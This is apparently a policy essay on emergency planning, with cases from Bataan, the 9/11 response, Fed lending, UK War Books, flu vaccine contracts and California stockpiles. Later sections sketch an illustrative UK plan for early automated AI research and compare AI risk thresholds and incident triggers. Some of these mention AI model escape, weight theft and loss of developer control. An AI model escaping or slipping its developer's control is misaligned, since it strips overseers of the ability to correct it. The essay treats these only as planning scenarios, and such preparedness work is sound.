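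Much of the later strategy survived the war's opening defeats. Between November 1943 and August 1944, American forces advanced west in stages like those the planners had described in 1935, capturing key islands in the Gilberts, Marshalls and Marianas. In a review of Edward Miller's history of the plan, Train (1993) writes that the attack on Pearl Harbor interrupted the planned path to victory but did not end it. The planners had always expected Japan to begin with a surprise attack, and in 1936 they warned that Hawaii's defence depended on good intelligence, but the attack still came as a surprise. The early relief of the Philippines never happened, and the planners wrongly assumed that Japan and the United States would fight alone.

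The more useful preparation for a two-ocean war came from studying a war that U.S. planners did not expect. From the early 1920s they examined a war against Britain and Japan together, which the Army's 1923 draft called unlikely. The Joint Board never adopted a plan for it, but the officers had to decide how to use a fleet too small for two oceans. They recommended winning in the Atlantic first while defending in the Pacific. According to the official history, this experience proved immensely useful in planning for the Second World War, although by then Germany was the enemy across the Atlantic and Britain was an ally.

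### Starting an old plan in a day

The Army in the Philippines had its own plan, WPO-3, for retreating to the Bataan peninsula and denying Japan the use of Manila Bay. General Douglas MacArthur thought it too passive and ordered his troops to stop any landing at the beaches. On 23 December 1941, a day after the main Japanese landing, he changed his mind, and his headquarters told commanders that "WPO-3 is in effect".

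*The Withdrawal Begins*, a chapter from another volume of the official history, explains that a longer message was unnecessary because every US Army officer who had spent six months in the islands knew the plan. During peacetime manoeuvres, staff had chosen and surveyed five defensive lines, each about one night's march from the next. Troops could start moving before written orders arrived.

MacArthur's men had positioned ammunition for a fight on the beaches, and one of his staff officers had warned before the main landing that they could not withdraw it in time. Within 24 hours of the decision to withdraw, quartermasters had stocked the island fortress of Corregidor for 10,000 men for six months. They could not do the same for Bataan, and they left large quantities of food behind in Manila. An inventory on 3 January found about 30 days of unbalanced rations for 100,000 people.

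The 80,000 soldiers and 26,000 civilians on the peninsula went on half rations three days later. *The Battling Bastards*, a later chapter of the same volume, puts the average daily issue in January and February at less than 30 ounces of food, compared with 71 for American soldiers in peacetime. Bataan surrendered on 9 April. Officers had revived the sequence of actions in a day, but they could not assemble the supplies it required, because MacArthur had prepared for a different battle.

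### Afghanistan in September 2001

American commanders had the opposite problem after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They had powerful forces but no plan with the right objective. Tommy Franks, who commanded US forces in the region, told investigators that the military had no "off-the-shelf plan" to eliminate al Qaeda in Afghanistan, according to *Wartime*, the 9/11 Commission report's chapter on the response.

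The military had a set of options called Infinite Resolve. According to the 9/11 Commission's *Staff Statement No. 6*, General Hugh Shelton, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had ordered work on them on 20 August 1998 as a follow-up to missile strikes intended to kill Osama bin Laden. In November 2000 the Pentagon began adding a longer, phased campaign. Franks did not consider any of this a plan for eliminating al Qaeda in Afghanistan. Meanwhile, President George W. Bush had quickly concluded that he would have to send in ground troops.

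Staff reused what they could. On the weekend of 15 September, Shelton briefed Bush on a preliminary plan that drew on the phased campaign and added the possible use of substantial ground forces. The CIA proposed sending teams to work with Afghan warlords, alongside military special forces. By then Pakistan had agreed to seven American demands, including one to let American aircraft fly over and land on its territory. Bush assigned the first tasks on 17 September. The bombing began on 7 October, 26 days after the attacks. On the evening of the attacks, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld had warned that major strikes could take up to 60 days to assemble.

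Officials therefore started quickly without a plan, but they had to choose the objective, negotiate access and design the campaign in the same few days. The domestic response also began with improvisation. Plans for keeping the government running went into effect on 11 September, but no agency's main job was to protect the country from such attacks. By 14 September Vice President Dick Cheney had decided to recommend a new White House office to coordinate the agencies that shared this responsibility.

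### The Federal Reserve reopens its old facilities

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had to invent much of its emergency lending after credit markets seized up in August 2007. It usually lent to banks, but much of the trouble was at securities dealers, money market funds and companies that borrowed by selling short-term debt known as commercial paper. It eventually lent to these markets under section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, a Depression-era power for "unusual and exigent circumstances". When Covid-19 disrupted the same markets in March 2020, the Fed brought back four of these emergency programmes, one of them under a new name.

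| What the Fed supported | First version: announced, then opened | 2020 version: announced, then opened |
|---|---|---|
| Securities dealers | 16 March, 17 March 2008 | 17 March, 20 March |
| Money market funds | 19 September, 22 September 2008 | 18 March, 23 March |
| Commercial paper | 7 October, 27 October 2008 | 17 March, 14 April |
| Loans bundled into securities | 25 November 2008, March 2009 | 23 March, 17 June |

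Experience did not reliably shorten the time between announcing a facility and opening it. The commercial paper facility opened 20 days after its announcement in the first crisis and 28 days after in 2020. Experience saved more time in deciding what to do. In the first crisis, the Fed announced the last of these four facilities more than 15 months after the first market freeze. In 2020 it announced all four within seven days. An announcement helps even before the facility opens, because lenders become more willing to buy a company's debt once they know that the central bank will soon do so.

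In 2020 the Fed again relied on section 13(3), but Congress had amended it in 2010 to allow only programmes open to a broad group of borrowers and to require the Treasury secretary's approval for each one. The Treasury also put $10 billion behind the 2020 commercial paper facility to absorb losses. A plan copied from the 2008 documents without legal review would have left out the Treasury's role.

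Staff started from the old term sheets, short documents that set out who can borrow, against what collateral and at what price. The new money market facility closely followed the old one but accepted more kinds of assets. Dealers could now borrow for up to 90 days instead of overnight. For ordinary commercial paper, the Fed first set the price at two percentage points above a benchmark rate, as it had in 2008, and within a week cut it for the safest borrowers.

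Staff knowledge is harder to measure. Lorie Logan, who ran the Fed's market operations in 2020, had worked in the New York Fed's markets group during the 2008 crisis, and the New York Fed again hired the asset manager PIMCO to help run the commercial paper facility. The Main Street programme, which supported loans to mid-sized companies and had no predecessor from 2008, did not start buying loans until July 2020, but it was also harder to run because it involved many individual borrowers. Not all of the speed in 2020 came from reuse, either, because that crisis arrived almost at once, while the earlier one developed slowly.

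### The UK's War Book

Britain once kept a single reference, the Government War Book, for putting the whole government on a war footing. The Committee of Imperial Defence, a body of ministers and military advisers, produced the first one shortly before the First World War. It listed what each department had to do as war approached, and officials kept the necessary telegrams and orders ready to send. On 29 July 1914, six days before Britain entered the war, the government sent the telegrams that began the precautionary stage.

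Officials also drafted an emergency powers bill well before the Second World War, and Parliament passed it in one day, on 24 August 1939. Cold War editions of the War Book included measures for nuclear attack, such as moving parts of the government to protected sites.

After the Cold War, the government let the War Book lapse. Later governments cannot simply update it, because the country has changed. For much of the Cold War, the state owned the telephone network, the railways and the electricity supply, so ministers could prepare instructions for organisations they controlled. Private companies now run much of this infrastructure, and ministers need contracts, goodwill or legal powers to direct them.

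The government is now reviving War Books under its Home Defence Programme, which aims to align military and civilian planning for international hostilities affecting the UK. The Cabinet Office says the new books will set out how departments would respond to conflict and threats against the UK mainland, and that a national exercise will follow in 2027. As is usual in Britain, the department that handles a subject day to day also leads the planning and response for it. In 2025 the Cabinet Office merged its long-term resilience and crisis management teams, so the people who prepare plans now work more closely with the people who would have to use them.

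The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make emergency regulations in the most serious emergencies, but the government is reviewing the Act and is not due to report until March 2027. Departments that write War Books before then may have to revise the sections on legal powers.

### When a detailed plan helps

The Prussian general Helmuth von Moltke claimed in the 19th century that "no plan of operations extends with any certainty beyond the first contact" with the enemy's main force. Dwight Eisenhower went further in 1957, saying "Plans are worthless, but planning is everything." Moltke's claim is easier to defend because it allows that a plan could be very valuable before that first contact.

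The study of war with Britain and Japan supports Eisenhower's view, since the officers who worked on it learned something useful without producing an approved plan. Bataan is a counterexample. Troops under attack could not have surveyed five defensive lines in an afternoon, and one short message could set them moving only because the details already existed. The Fed's experience falls between the two, since staff needed both the old documents and the judgement to change them.

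Mengesha and colleagues ask whether a government could improvise a given capability in time. The same test helps to decide how much detail each step of a plan needs. If lawyers need three weeks to draft an order that ministers will need within two days of an emergency starting, the lawyers should draft it in advance. If officials can arrange a public briefing in two hours and will have a day to do it, a line in the plan is enough. Detail is also more valuable when many organisations have to act together but cannot easily communicate, and when the first steps will be the same however the emergency develops.

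A detailed plan does harm when it leaves leaders with only one way to respond. On 1 August 1914, Kaiser Wilhelm II briefly believed that France might stay out of the war and asked to send the whole German army east against Russia. His chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke the Younger, refused, saying that nobody could improvise the deployment of a million men. The general staff had stopped updating its separate plan for an eastern deployment in 1913. The officer in charge of the railways later argued that he could have redirected the trains, so Moltke's attachment to the existing plan may have been a bigger obstacle than the railways.

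The UK relied on a single influenza scenario, which was a milder form of the same defect. A plan can set out a full schedule for the first days and much looser instructions for later, and name the points at which its owner has to choose between alternatives. The owner also needs explicit permission to abandon a step. Otherwise the safest course for a nervous official is to follow the plan even when its assumptions have proved wrong.

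### An illustrative plan for AI that arrives three years early

The plan below is an invented example for the UK. In it, the government officially forecasts that AI systems able to conduct AI research without human researchers will arrive in 2030. On a Monday in 2027, the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, triggers the plan by confirming in writing that an American developer already has such a system.

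| Item | ILLUSTRATION ONLY: early arrival of automated AI research |
|---|---|
| Objective | For 30 days, find out what the system can do, reduce the risk of theft or escape, protect essential services, and keep open the choice between faster adoption and tighter control |
| Owner | The science secretary. The security minister takes over if the science secretary cannot be reached within two hours |
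| Powers available now | Existing powers over departments and regulated industries; voluntary agreements with developers; emergency regulations only if the legal tests are met |
| Power to prepare | A draft bill to require test results from developers and let the owner order UK data centres to stop specified AI work |
| Resources | 40 named officials from six departments, secure communications, rented computing power for tests and £20 million approved in advance |
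| First day: within 2 hours | The owner informs the prime minister, calls the developer's named contact and asks it to delay wider use |
| First day: by noon | The Cabinet Office brings the departments together; cyber officials check the model's security with the developer and warn operators of essential services |
| First day: by evening | The Foreign Office agrees a contact in Washington; ministers decide what to tell the public |
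| First month: by day 7 | The Institute repeats the main tests; departments list the policies that depend on the 2030 forecast |
| First month: by day 14 | Ministers decide whether to introduce the bill; the Treasury presents options for job losses and lower tax receipts |
| First month: by day 30 | Ministers adopt a longer-term plan, renew this one for another 30 days or end it |
| Who may change it | The owner may drop or reorder any action and must record why. Only the prime minister may change the objective |
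| Review date | 1 March 2027, then every six months while the plan is dormant; day 30 once it is in force |

In American terms, this is about as detailed as a base plan. Before anyone could rely on it, the Cabinet Office would need to attach the contact list, the draft bill and the test instructions, which would take too long to prepare on the day. Someone would also have to keep the 40 names current. The actions after the first week are mostly decisions, because nobody can sensibly schedule a response to test results that do not yet exist.

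The plan depends on news reaching the owner quickly. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers a single AI project run by the US government and suggests modelling its emergency reports on CRITIC, a system for carrying urgent intelligence to the president and other senior officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut delivery time to the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Hastings-Woodhouse also recommends that staff report a worrying capability well before it reaches the level at which work must stop, which would give the plan's owner some time to prepare.

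The entry on legal powers is the weakest. Emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act require an event that threatens serious damage, and a successful laboratory test may not qualify. Even if ministers could make the regulations, they would lapse after 30 days and could not compel a developer in California. The US government might have more leverage. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that it could use the Defense Production Act to make companies accept government contracts and to control the supply of computing power, but says it is contested whether this is feasible, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. A British plan would have to rely on cooperation from the developer or the US government, so officials should seek agreements with both before the plan is activated.

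## Deciding in advance what sets the plan in motion

Someone has to notice that a plan is needed and then start it. Planners can decide much of this beforehand by writing down what to watch for, who watches for it, who may start the plan and how it ends. Otherwise, officials have to argue about these questions during the emergency.

### Signposts and two kinds of trigger

A signpost provides information, such as a rise in flu cases that may worry a health ministry, but it doesn't commit anyone to act. A trigger sets the plan in motion, either automatically when a measurement crosses a set threshold or when a named person decides to start it.

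| | Signpost | Automatic trigger | Trigger that needs a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Weekly rate of patients seeing a doctor about flu | Halt in US share trading after the S&P 500 index falls 7% | Pandemic declaration by the World Health Organization (WHO) in 2009 |
| Who observes | Health agencies | The exchanges' computers | National laboratories and health ministries |
| Who decides | Nobody | Nobody on the day, because the rule already exists | WHO's director-general, advised by experts |
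| How fast | Weekly | Seconds | Seven weeks from the first reports |
| What stops it | Officials stop collecting the figures | 15 minutes pass | The director-general declares the pandemic over |

Automatic triggers work best when the measurement is reliable, time is short and the action is easy to reverse. Leaving the decision to a person allows for judgement, but it takes longer, and that person may put it off. One organisation's decision can also be an automatic trigger for another. In 2009 WHO officials had to judge whether a pandemic had begun, and the UK had already signed vaccine contracts that a WHO declaration would trigger.

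### The 2009 vaccine contracts

A vaccine for a new strain of influenza takes four to six months to produce, and in a pandemic every country wants it at once. In July 2007 the UK therefore signed advance contracts with the manufacturers GlaxoSmithKline and Baxter that entitled it to a share of each company's output once WHO declared Phase 6, the top of its pandemic scale. *The 2009 Influenza Pandemic* (Hine, 2010), an independent review for the UK's four governments, found that ministers could then order between 30 million and 132 million doses. The upper figure allowed two doses for everyone.

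WHO's scale measured how widely a virus was spreading between people, but not how ill it made them. Planners had been thinking mainly of H5N1 bird flu, which killed about 60% of people with confirmed infections, so they assumed a pandemic would be severe. But H1N1, or "swine flu", which appeared in Mexico and the United States in April 2009, was mild for most people.

Scientific advisers recommended on 8 May that the UK order vaccine as early as possible. Nobody knew when Phase 6 would come, so officials began negotiating a separate deal to buy some sooner. On 11 May ministers agreed to use that deal to buy enough vaccine for 45% of the population, and three days later the health secretary told Parliament that the government intended to cover everyone. WHO declared Phase 6 on 11 June, before officials had finished the separate deal, and on 17 June ministers confirmed the order for the whole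 population.

In October, trials showed that one dose was enough, which roughly halved the amount needed. Baxter had accepted a break clause when it amended its contract in 2009, but GSK had refused one. By then the government had ordered 90 million doses from GSK, including 30 million as insurance against production problems. It did not reach an agreement to reduce the order to just under 35 million until April 2010. According to The Independent's *Swine flu outbreak cost UK £1.2bn*, people in priority groups in England received about 4.88 million doses, and the health department still held just over 20 million for England.

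Hine put the cost of preparation at about £655 million and the cost of the response at £587 million, although some of the figures cover only England. The UK had recorded 457 deaths by March 2010. The Independent's *Swine flu plan cost £1.2bn but report praises response* reports that the chief medical officer had warned of as many as 65,000 deaths.

The trigger's failure to account for severity explains little of the surplus. Ministers chose how much vaccine to order, and four weeks before the declaration they had announced that they intended to cover everyone. A trigger based on severity might have led to the same result. WHO's *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011), the report of an outside review committee, concluded that severity remained very uncertain well past the time when countries had to order vaccine. In an early study of 899 hospital patients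 in Mexico, 58 became critically ill and 41% of those died.

The contracts' clearer fault was that they set out how purchasing would start but included no agreed way to end it. A standard government break clause would have let the UK cancel later deliveries and pay only the costs the supplier had already incurred. Hine still thought the contracts valuable and did not criticise ministers for ordering enough for everyone, but she recommended that future contracts leave the final quantity flexible.

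WHO's declaration also triggered spending by others, which led critics to accuse it of rushing to Phase 6 to enrich vaccine companies. The WHO committee found no evidence of commercial influence, and found that officials had waited until sustained spread in several regions was undeniable. But WHO had added to the suspicion by keeping the names of its emergency advisers secret until the pandemic was over and by changing online descriptions of a pandemic without explanation.

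### Measuring the wrong thing

The UK began by trying to slow the virus by testing suspected cases and giving preventive drugs to their contacts. On 6 May ministers agreed that this phase would end when there was "sustained community transmission", but Hine heard that nobody had defined this clearly enough. Staff already tracing contacts also had to gather proof of it. The phase lasted until 2 July, longer than planned, and some contributors told Hine that only the virus's mildness had made this possible. In a severe pandemic, public health teams would probably have run out of capacity before the phase ended.

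A single national trigger also suited few places, because London and the West Midlands had many cases while other areas had hardly any. Hine proposed agreeing the triggers nationally but letting each area apply them to its own circumstances.

The flu telephone service in England shows how a sensible indicator can fail to show a problem. By mid-July family doctors reported that they were close to being overwhelmed. The NHS's general advice line answered fewer than 10% of calls within a minute, and half of all callers hung up before being answered. Yet the recorded rate of flu consultations was still below the epidemic level, partly because it left out healthy people who were worried. If the government had waited for that level, the flu service might not have opened on 23 July. Hine recommended basing the triggers for opening and closing the service on how much work doctors could handle.

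The WHO committee suggested reducing the pandemic scale to perhaps three phases, because the existing scale had more phases than there were different responses. It also recommended measuring severity in every flu epidemic, so that officials would have baseline figures, and some practice in using them, before the next pandemic.

### The swine flu programme of 1976

The United States had made a worse mistake in 1976. That February, a recruit at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, died of influenza. Laboratories identified a swine virus that experts thought was related to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. Several hundred recruits had caught it, but investigators found no spread beyond the base. On 24 March, President Gerald Ford announced a programme to vaccinate every American.

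*The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), by the political scientist Richard Neustadt and the physician Harvey Fineberg, criticised the programme's officials for deciding more than they had to in March. Manufacturers needed orders that spring to have vaccine ready for winter, but officials could have waited to learn whether the virus had reappeared before deciding to inject it. The proposal that reached Ford combined the two decisions. Officials also did not set a date for reconsidering or specify what evidence would prompt them to do so. Once Ford had committed himself in public, stopping would therefore have meant admitting a mistake.

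Insurers refused to cover the manufacturers, so in August Congress made the federal government liable for injury claims. Vaccination began in October, although the virus had not spread. Officials suspended it on 16 December because some of the more than 40 million people vaccinated had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. Later studies put the added risk at roughly one case per 100,000 people vaccinated.

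Some experts had favoured making the vaccine and storing it. Waiting to use it would have carried a real risk, because influenza might have spread faster than health workers could distribute the stock. But with separate triggers, officials could at least have weighed that risk again in September, after a summer without cases. Stockpiling the vaccine would have cost money but made nobody ill.

The UK did better in 2009 because it decided separately on buying vaccine and using it, so it could stop vaccinating long before it could stop buying. Vaccination started with health workers and people at high risk, then extended to children under five. In January 2010 advisers recommended against extending it further because the virus was fading.

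### Weighing false alarms against late action

A lower threshold for starting a plan produces more false alarms but fewer late responses. As an example with invented figures, suppose an agency checks once a year whether AI progress has sped up sharply, and there is a 10% chance in any year that it has. Starting the plan needlessly costs £50 million, and starting it late costs £1 billion.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
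|---|---|---|
| Chance of a false alarm in a normal year | 20% | 2% |
| Chance of missing a real acceleration | 5% | 40% |
| Expected yearly cost of false alarms | 0.9 × 0.20 × £50m = £9m | 0.9 × 0.02 × £50m = £0.9m |
| Expected yearly cost of late action | 0.1 × 0.05 × £1,000m = £5m | 0.1 × 0.40 × £1,000m = £40m |
| Total | £14m | £40.9m |

The low threshold is much cheaper, even though about two-thirds of its alarms would be false. But if a false alarm cost £500 million, the totals would be £95 million for the low threshold and £49 million for the high one. This is the reason to split a plan up, with cheap, reversible steps starting at a low threshold and expensive ones only at a high threshold.

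The better threshold also depends on how likely the event is. With the original costs, the high threshold is cheaper when the yearly chance of an acceleration is below about 2.5%. Officials who trust an official forecast that the event is unlikely will therefore want a higher threshold than colleagues who doubt it, even if they agree about everything else. The calculation leaves out how much repeated false alarms reduce people's willingness to respond, which is hard to estimate.

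### What could trigger an AI plan

The simplest measure is the amount of computation used to train a model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that the EU AI Act presumes a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. This measure suits an automatic trigger because developers can count the operations early. But computation is an input, so a developer with a better training method can build a more dangerous model without using more of it. WHO's pandemic phases had a similar weakness, because they tracked a disease's spread, which was easier to establish than its harm.

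Test results measure AI capability fairly directly, but they can take months to show that progress has sped up. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, cite an estimate that the length of software task AI can complete, measured by the time a person would need, doubles about every seven months. If the doubling time fell to three and a half months, task length would quadruple in seven months instead of doubling. If the measurement could be wrong by a factor of two, officials would need at least seven months to be confident that the trend had changed.

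Training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, is available while the model is still learning, so it could give earlier warning than tests of the finished product. But developers use different text, which makes their figures hard to compare, and a given improvement in loss does not reliably correspond to a particular ability.

The share of AI research done by AI would show most directly whether AI was speeding up its own development, but that share is hard to define. If AI writes 95% of the code while people choose every experiment, saying that AI does 95% of the research overstates its role. Fist and colleagues suggest tracking how much computing power goes to experiments designed by AI, how often people review or correct its work, and how far internal models are ahead of public ones. They found that US federal and state law required very little public disclosure of such figures.

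### How developers' thresholds differ

Several developers have published thresholds in their frontier safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities they test for and how they will respond. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared the wording on cyberattacks in versions dated from April 2025 to February 2026. OpenAI's "High" level applied if a model could automate either complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and use of important vulnerabilities. Google DeepMind's threshold applied if a model would add expected harm "at severe scale". Anthropic still tested for cyber capabilities but had dropped them from its thresholds.

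The same model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold before Google DeepMind's, and Anthropic could have no threshold that applies to it. Outsiders would struggle to check this because companies often rely on private tests.

To put such thresholds on a common scale, Anterola and colleagues estimate the harm from each type of attack:

expected yearly harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

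One way to estimate the harm an AI model adds is to subtract the harm expected without AI from the harm expected with it, then adjust for how widely the developer releases the model. As an invented example, suppose there are 1,000 attacks a year, each with a 2% chance of success, and each successful attack does £1 million of damage. The expected harm is £20 million a year. If AI raises the number of attacks to 1,500 and the chance of success to 3%, the expected harm rises to £45 million, so AI adds £25 million. Releasing the model only to vetted customers might cut that added harm by 60%, to £10 million. A regulator could set its threshold in pounds and let developers choose how to stay below it.

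The inputs are hard to find. Anterola and colleagues describe their cyber values as illustrative, and they judged the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support any number. For automated AI research, they propose measuring the rate of AI progress, establishing its normal trend and checking whether a new model breaks it. This method needs no estimate of harm, but a government could not learn from a break in the trend what danger to prepare for.

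### Proposals for government and international triggers

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes a sequence of eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response. Each incident ends in one of three categories: escalate, alert (share information or offer support) or discard. Three kinds of event lead straight to escalation without proof of harm: AI assistance with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights, and loss of control by the developer. The paper bases this on WHO's rule that countries must report even a single case of certain diseases, such as smallpox.

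Existing laws are mostly triggered by harm. Under SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, the theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage, according to Gomez and colleagues. By then the thief may have had the model for months. The developer would know about the theft but might never learn of the damage, and a hospital or bank that saw the damage might not know what caused it.

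The criteria also group incidents that share a cause, so that many small harms can together trigger an escalation. Gomez and colleagues tried them on ten cases, of which five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no action. The criteria worked well for a state-sponsored cyberattack. They were less suited to continuous harms, such as worsening mental illness among chatbot users, because such harms have no clear start and would keep the alarm on permanently. Gomez and colleagues suggest setting a normal level for these harms and responding to an abnormal change, as banks do with fraud losses. Ten cases are too few to estimate how often the criteria would raise false alarms.

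Fist and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, propose risk thresholds for AI research done by AI. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, would develop them with companies and outside experts. If a threshold were crossed, the government would consider moving researchers and computing power away from the riskiest automated research and towards safety work, defences and practical uses of AI. The government would still decide whether to act, which makes sense for a step this expensive. CAISI would place observers inside the companies and have a direct line to a senior official.

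It is less clear how fast this would work. The Institute for Progress itself asks how long policymakers would have if capabilities kept growing exponentially. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that the window for action may close once very rapid self-improvement begins. A committee that meets monthly could miss it. Easy steps, such as repeating tests or warning other governments, should therefore be automatic while ministers consider the rest.

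### When experts disagree about whether a threshold has been crossed

Experts have already disagreed about whether AI progress has accelerated. Fist and colleagues report that Anthropic's tests suggested its Mythos models had set a new, steeper trend, while measurements by Epoch AI, an independent research group, showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. A government may have to act before it has the better evidence that might settle such a dispute.

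While the evidence is uncertain, the burden of proof determines which measures apply. In the 2009 flu pandemic, the UK continued its containment measures until someone could prove sustained transmission, so uncertainty prolonged them. If an AI plan started only after someone proved that a model had crossed a threshold, uncertainty would keep the plan from starting, and developers would benefit from withholding data. The alternative is to act unless experts can rule out that the threshold has been crossed, as Anthropic did in May 2025 when it applied stricter safeguards to a new model.

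Neither rule suits every action. The invented example below applies different ones to the UK plan for automated AI research that arrives early.

| | Repeat the tests | Start the 30-day plan | Compel developers to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set off by | Two of three agreed measures rise above trend, or a developer reports a theft or escape | The AI Security Institute confirms that the system exists, or cannot rule it out | Tests show a serious danger that voluntary steps have not reduced |
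| Who observes | The Institute's analysts | The Institute's testers | The Institute and outside evaluators |
| Who decides | Nobody; automatic | The Institute's director | Ministers, then Parliament |
| Time limit | Same day | Five days after testing begins | Ministers decide by day 14 of the plan |
| If experts disagree | Testing goes ahead | The plan starts | Ministers publish both views and decide |
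| What stops it | The Institute rules out a crossing | Day 30, unless ministers renew it | An expiry date in the law |

The five-day limit matters most if the developer refuses access. The testers could not then rule out that the threshold had been crossed, so the plan would start, and the developer could not prevent this by staying silent. A false alarm would cost at most the £20 million approved in advance and would take up the time of 40 officials. Compulsory limits could cost far more and would be harder to undo, so they need stronger evidence and a decision by elected politicians.

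## Paying for standby capacity and keeping it in working order

Starting a plan on time achieves little if its supplies have expired or its ships cannot sail. Standby capacity is the staff, stocks, factories, ships or credit lines that an institution keeps ready for an emergency. It costs money every year and deteriorates when unused.

### When standby capacity is worth its cost

The break-even test for a £10 million AI team also works for costs that recur every year. Such a cost is worth paying if

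yearly cost < yearly probability of the event × loss it would avert

In 2006, worried about H5N1 bird flu, California spent about $200 million on masks, ventilators, mobile hospitals and other supplies. *California Pandemic Preparedness Defunding in 2011 Costing Lives a Decade Later* (Symon, 2020) reports that the programme then cost $5.8 million a year to run. At a 3% annual chance of a pandemic, the figure that British officials gave Matt Hancock, the upkeep is worth paying for if it would avert at least $193 million of losses in a pandemic ($5.8 million ÷ 0.03). At a 0.3% chance, it would have to avert at least $1.93 billion.

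This calculation excludes the purchase price because the state had already spent that money. For the decision in 2006, the price counted. Spread over ten years without interest, it adds $20 million a year, so at 3% the whole programme had to avert about $860 million. Keeping the equipment was therefore much easier to justify than buying it.

Capability-based planning favours equipment that is useful in several kinds of emergency. Such equipment is easier to justify because the expected savings from each kind add up. The figures below are invented.

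| Event | Yearly probability | Loss averted | Expected yearly saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | 3% | $100m | $3m |
| Major earthquake | 2% | $150m | $3m |
| Large wildfire | 10% | $10m | $1m |
| All three | | | $7m |

The three events together justify spending $5.8 million a year, though no single one would. The California Department of Finance made this argument in *Preparing for Natural and Intentional Disasters* (2006), which pointed out that supplies for an influenza pandemic could also serve in other catastrophes, which it considered certain to happen. The argument covers only resources that the emergencies have in common, such as hospital beds, and not antiviral drugs, which are no use after an earthquake.

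The calculation also assumes that the equipment works. If the chance of that is only 50%, the expected saving in the table falls to $3.5 million and the programme no longer pays for itself.

One objection is that the probability is a guess. This matters most for expensive preparations, where an official who wants a particular answer can choose the probability that produces it.

The loss that standby capacity would avert can be just as uncertain. In 2020 the US Army Corps of Engineers had contractors build emergency field hospitals for more than $660 million, and most of the hospitals treated no Covid-19 patients, according to Michigan Public's *U.S. Field Hospitals Stand Down, Most Without Treating Any COVID-19 Patients* (2020). The Associated Press (2021) reported that California spent nearly $200 million on temporary care sites that gave little help in its worst surge, partly because ordinary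 hospitals could expand more than planners had thought. A 2006 estimate of what extra beds would save in a pandemic could easily have been far too high.

The other objection is that the money has other uses. California had a $26 billion shortfall when it cut the programme in 2011. A preparation that passes the test returns more than it costs, but another programme might return even more. This is a fair reason to cut some preparations if officials compare them with the alternatives on the same basis. Officials are less likely to do so because voters neglect preparedness but notice a closed library at once. Cutting the $5.8 million also closed only about 0.02% of the shortfall.

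### California's hospitals and ventilators

The 2006 purchase included 50 million N95 masks, 2,400 ventilators, 21,000 patient beds and three 200-bed mobile hospitals. The hospitals cost $18.3 million. Each was a set of tents with surgical rooms and a digital X-ray machine, and was supposed to take less than three days to set up.

Upkeep of California's three mobile hospitals cost $1.7 million a year until Governor Jerry Brown cut the funding, according to California Healthline's *State Officials Seek Ways To Cut Costs Associated With Mobile Hospitals*. Officials then considered keeping them more cheaply by moving them to smaller warehouses, allowing five or seven days to set them up, and letting the manufacturer lease out two of them in return for waiving its $1 million annual fee. They also considered shipping the hospitals to Haiti.

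In the Los Angeles Times' *Save California's 'hospitals in a box'* (2011), state legislator Bonnie Lowenthal had warned about the cut. She argued that without maintenance the hospitals would be "as good as useless" in a disaster, because staff would lose time recalibrating instruments and replacing old medicines.

California gave most of the supplies to local hospitals, and nobody maintained them, CalMatters (2020) reported. In March 2020 Governor Gavin Newsom said that the state's 514 remaining ventilators had not been unboxed since 2011 and did not work. Bloom Energy, a fuel cell company, was repairing several hundred of them, along with 170 broken ventilators that the federal government had sent to Los Angeles County. The state still had 21 million N95 masks. CalMatters reported that all had expired, while KFF Health News, in *As California Taps Pandemic Stockpile for Bird Flu*, says only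 that some had.

The mobile hospitals were more useful than Lowenthal had feared, though officials split them up and sent parts to hospitals in trouble instead of using them whole. Tents probably tolerate neglect better than ventilators do, and according to ASPR TRACIE, a federal information service on health emergencies, groups of three to six tents at times nearly doubled the space of some emergency departments.

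During the pandemic, California rebuilt its stockpile until it was large enough to fill 52 football fields. By late 2024 the stockpile had shrunk to about twelve and a half fields. The state had cut funding for protective equipment by a third and was taking nearly $40 million over four years out of a $175 million disaster stockpile budget. Some of this was reasonable, because the state held 101 million masks, 26 million more than its own guideline recommended. Legislators who thought a pandemic unlikely had also considered the 2011 cuts reasonable.

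### Emergent's vaccine plant in Baltimore

California let working equipment decay. In Baltimore, the US government paid for capacity that had never run at the scale it needed.

The drug manufacturer Emergent BioSolutions owned the Bayview plant, one of the sites that the US health department relied on to make vaccines quickly in an emergency. In May 2020 the department gave Emergent a contract worth $628 million, which later changes raised to about $651 million. *Preliminary Findings from Investigation into Emergent BioSolutions, Inc* (2021), a staff report from the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, describes the terms. About $542 million of the total was a fee for reserving space and equipment, at more than $27 million a month. The fee counted towards the price of any vaccine the government ordered, and Emergent kept it even in months when the government ordered nothing.

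The contract required Emergent to keep the plant ready, but the fee did not depend on proof that it was. Emergent's finance chief told investors that the reservation itself cost the company very little.

The government had already seen warning signs. In April 2020, inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, found untrained staff and weak protection against contamination. An adviser to the government's vaccine programme visited in June and reported that Bayview had concentrated on research and development for more than eight years. Most of its large equipment did not suit the new vaccines, and its staffing plans looked inadequate.

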